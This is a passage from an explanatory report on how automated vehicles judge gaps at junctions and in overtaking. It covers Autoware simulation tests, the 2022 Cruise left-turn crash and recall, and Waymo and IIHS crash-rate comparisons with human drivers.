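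The first part of the assessment works like a driving test with 14 situations. In most of them, the researchers varied the other road user's speed and starting distance. They calculated how hard the AV would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision, compared this with recorded human driving, and left out cases that were trivial or impossible. Autoware drove each remaining case three times and failed a situation if it collided even once. It passed six of the 14. The table shows the situations closest to gap acceptance and overtaking.

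| Situation | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| AV turns left across an oncoming car | 273 | 7 (2.6%) |
| Oncoming car turns left across the AV's path | 297 | 165 (55.6%) |
| AV enters a roundabout | 120 | 8 (6.7%) |
| Another car enters a roundabout in front of the AV | 222 | 102 (45.9%) |
| Oncoming car moves into the AV's lane | 153 | 109 (71.2%) |
| Another car cuts in | 108 | 0 |

The researchers chose many difficult cases on purpose, so these percentages are not estimates of how often Autoware would crash on a road.

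To judge how cautious the AV was, they compared its shortest TTC in each run with those of two reference drivers, one who brakes immediately and one who brakes after 1.5 seconds. If these drivers' shortest TTCs were 2 seconds and 1 second, the AV's driving would count as normal if its shortest TTC was between 1 and 2 seconds, and as ultra-conservative if it was above 2.8 seconds.

When Autoware turned left, 245 of the 266 runs without a collision (92%) were ultra-conservative on this measure. Only 29 of the same runs were ultra-conservative when measured by the AV's distance from the area where the two paths crossed, so the result depends on the measure. But the AV also waited a long time, and in 83% of these runs at least 5 seconds passed between one vehicle leaving that area and the other entering it.

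All seven collisions began with the AV 0.4 to 1.1 seconds from impact. It braked immediately each time, but too gently, at an average of 1.9 to 2.7 m/s². From its usual turning speed of 3.6 m/s, the AV needs 2.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 2.3 m/s², but less than 1 metre at 7 m/s², which is about the limit on a dry road.

Autoware was therefore too cautious when it had plenty of time and braked too weakly when it did not. The same pattern appeared in the cut-in test, where the AV's average braking was between 1.7 and 2.1 m/s² in every run, although the braking it needed ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². Most encounters need only gentle braking, so such a system seems cautious on average, but its caution gives little protection in the few that need more.

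The AV also drove much less cautiously when it had the right of way. In 102 of the 165 collisions with a left-turning car, the AV was 1.9 to 3.9 seconds away when the other car began to turn. It continued at 5 m/s and either braked about 2.3 seconds later (79 runs) or did not brake at all (23 runs). In the runs without a collision, it was already slowing down when the turn began. The late or absent braking would make sense if the planner predicted that the other driver would wait, but the researchers treated the software as a black box and did not record its predictions.

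The test with an oncoming car in the AV's lane most closely resembles an overtaking driver misjudging the gap. Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs. Forty-four runs had no collision, but 24 of those ended before the two cars met.

In the second part of the assessment, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps in traffic. The simulator makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers more common than it is on real roads, then corrects for this when calculating the crash rate. For example, if drivers run red lights 100 times too often, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. The estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the simulator counts any contact as a crash, while official records usually leave out minor crashes.

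Both prediction errors described at the start occurred during the laps. Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light because its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account and predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going. At roundabouts, it failed to slow for drivers who were clearly about to push in, and responded only once they were in its path.

Autoware is mainly a research platform, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems. They also tested a Tesla on the real track, with a dummy car turning left in front of it. The Tesla passed all five cases, but a system that failed 45% of such cases would still pass five in a row about one time in 20.

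### The Cruise left turn

A crash on 3 June 2022 is a rare case in which the company disclosed what its vehicle had predicted. The vehicle belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi operator whose largest shareholder was General Motors. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which it filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives this sequence:

1. The driverless AV began a left turn across oncoming traffic.
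2. An oncoming car approached at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph.
3. The AV predicted that the car would turn right, into the road that the AV was entering.
4. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, and the AV stopped in the intersection.
5. The car left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the AV.

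*Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022) reports minor injuries and "major" damage in the crash. The police found the other driver most at fault, for speeding and using the wrong lane.

The AV correctly identified the car as dangerous but mispredicted its path. The car's lane suggested a right turn, but its speed was evidence against one. On a dry road, a car can take a bend with a radius of 15 metres at no more than about 37 km/h, so this car would have had to slow sharply before turning. A prediction model that gave more weight to speed might have allowed for both a right turn and the car going straight on. Braking was the safer choice only if the driver turned right. The driver went straight on, and braking left the AV stationary in the car's path.

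Cruise stopped its whole fleet from making such turns and reduced the area where it operated. On 6 July it released new software with better predictions, then gradually reintroduced left turns. Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall, filed in August, covered the 80 vehicles that had used the old software. In a fuller version of the filing, *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), Cruise adds that NHTSA had suggested informing the public through a recall notice.

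Cruise described the crash as the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. The figure is still useful because it measures crashes per turn, while most crash statistics give only the miles driven.

### Crash rates by type

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

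The next table breaks down the injury crashes by type. "Expected" is the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95% intervals come from a standard calculation on the crash counts and account only for chance variation in Waymo's own numbers.

| Injury crashes | Expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
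| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| All types | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intersection result is the most relevant to gap acceptance, and it is too large to be explained by chance. However, the intersection category combines left turns with other conflicts. A robotaxi can also choose a route with fewer difficult turns, so a low crash rate per mile does not necessarily mean an equally low rate per turn.

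Waymo increases the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the intersection result hardly changes, but the expected number of front-to-rear injury crashes falls from 169 to about 115, and Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark falls from 48% to 23%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmark for crashes in which an airbag deployed, so that comparison does not depend on the estimate of unreported crashes. Its cars had 34 front-to-rear crashes of this kind, compared with 57 expected, a reduction of about 41%.

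The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. AV companies have to report far more minor incidents than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

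That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Electrek gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With allowance for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. Auto Service World reports that Waymo also had lower rates of T-bone, angle and sideswipe crashes, the types a badly judged gap would be most likely to cause.

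IIHS's results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo also adjusts its benchmark to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both analyses favour Waymo, but the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the comparison.

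The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a limitation of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, but 22% of the crashes involving human drivers happened on freeways. If freeways account for more than 22% of the miles people drive, including freeway driving makes human drivers look safer than they are on city streets and understates Waymo's advantage.

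The other limitation, which favours Waymo, is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), the Waymo car was empty in 31 crashes, apparently out of the 64. This may explain part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found, but it does not affect the overall crash rate.

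Both comparisons average over human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, used a higher standard, Waymo's earlier reference model, which represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. They simulated both the model and Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that another road user had started. In the 16 conflicts that the software entered, it removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while the attentive driver model removed 84%. The results suggest that Waymo's advantage comes from more than staying sober and alert, though the study relies on simulation and was done by Waymo's own researchers.

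### Do cautious vehicles get hit from behind?

A common criticism of AVs is that they brake when the driver behind does not expect it. NHTSA opened an investigation into this in December 2022, after three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. All three vehicles had a safety driver on board.

The investigation led to a recall of 1,194 vehicles in August 2024. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes: wrong predictions about the road user behind, less precise sensing at close range, and mistaken reactions to something ahead. Cruise updated its perception, prediction and planning software. It also gave NHTSA data showing that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but the filing lacks the figures needed to check this.

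Crash reports seem to support the criticism at first. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract data from 970 Californian reports dated between 2014 and March 2026. The largest group was rear-end crashes that involved the AV stopping (266 reports, 27.4%), followed by conflicts at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of the injury crashes expected for human drivers.

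But these figures are shares of crashes, so a vehicle that rarely has other kinds of crashes will have a high share of rear-end crashes even if it has few of them. Waymo vehicles have fewer rear-end crashes per mile than human drivers.

That category combines crashes in which Waymo's car hits another vehicle with those in which another vehicle hits Waymo's car. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* separates them in its abstract. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles.

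The second figure is evidence against the idea that caution increases rear-end crashes overall. The smaller reduction is unsurprising because a car has limited control over the driver behind it. Drivers might also leave more room behind a recognisable AV, although the Dutch field test described earlier found no difference in following distance.

Unnecessary braking could still cause some of the remaining crashes. Waymo's cars may brake smoothly most of the time, which could outweigh the occasional stop that surprises the driver behind. To find out, researchers would need to separate crashes after unnecessary braking from those in which the AV had stopped for a red light or a queue. They would also need to know how often human drivers brake unnecessarily.

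Waymo's cars hit vehicles in front at a low rate, which also helps answer the question the cut-in study left open. Drivers may leave Waymo's cars less room when they cut in, but there is no sign that the cars often hit them as a result.

### More assertive driving

An AV that waits less may be less likely to freeze or surprise the driver behind, but it has less margin if another driver does not yield. In the earlier expected-cost example, going first was better only when the planner accurately estimated the risk that the other driver would not yield.

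The Waymo update described at the start, which made its cars "confidently assertive", is a deliberate change of this kind. The accounts of abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns show what bothered people about the cars' driving, but they don't show whether crashes became more common.

By a rough calculation from Waymo's published figures, its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about half. The company's explanation of its statistics uses an earlier total of 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By June 2026 the total was 79 in 271.3 million miles, which leaves 45 crashes in the later 200.2 million miles, or 0.22 per million. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 27% and 70%. The human benchmark hardly changed, so a move to safer streets is unlikely to explain the fall.

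This improvement can't be attributed to the assertive driving, because Waymo changed many other things over the same period and the figures don't cleanly separate miles driven before and after the update. However, the figures make it unlikely that greater assertiveness caused a large overall increase in serious crashes. A smaller increase in one type of crash, such as those during lane changes, could still be hidden in the total.

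Waymo could test the effect directly by installing the more assertive software on a random half of its cars in one city. Because crashes are so rare, it should also record how often other drivers had to brake hard or swerve.

### What the records leave out

An ordinary crash record does not include the planner's predictions. If an AV slows at a junction and the car behind hits it, the AV may have slowed because its planner predicted that a waiting driver would pull out, or because the AV misidentified a shadow. Only the first would be a failure of the driver model. To tell them apart, investigators would need the AV's logged predictions from the seconds before the crash.

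Which vehicle struck the other is a poor measure of whether the AV contributed to a crash. NHTSA (2026) reports, in slides on crashes at different levels of automation, that the vehicle with the automated system was struck in 95% of crashes that involved reversing. Auto Service World reports that Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in only about 14% of the police-reportable crashes. But in the Cruise left turn, the other car struck the AV, and a wrong prediction by the AV still contributed to the crash.

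Crash records omit encounters that end without contact. They don't show when an AV pushes into a gap and a human driver brakes just in time, or when an AV waits through ten safe gaps and blocks the road. The Autoware assessment could identify both excessive caution and weak braking because the researchers recorded every run, including the uneventful ones.

Comparing companies is also difficult. IIHS points out that US rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

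The records contain very little evidence about overtaking. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five large urban areas, where cars seldom need to enter the oncoming lane to pass a moving vehicle at speed. Even on these streets, the evidence on head-on crashes is weak. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, and the 95% interval runs from a 68% reduction to a 31% increase.

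On a rural two-lane road, an oncoming AV would have to predict whether a driver will overtake from several hundred metres away, often beyond the range of its sensors, and an overtaking AV would have to judge gaps of a similar length. Testing these abilities would take trials on a closed track, followed by records from AVs that regularly drive on such roads, rather than more city driving.
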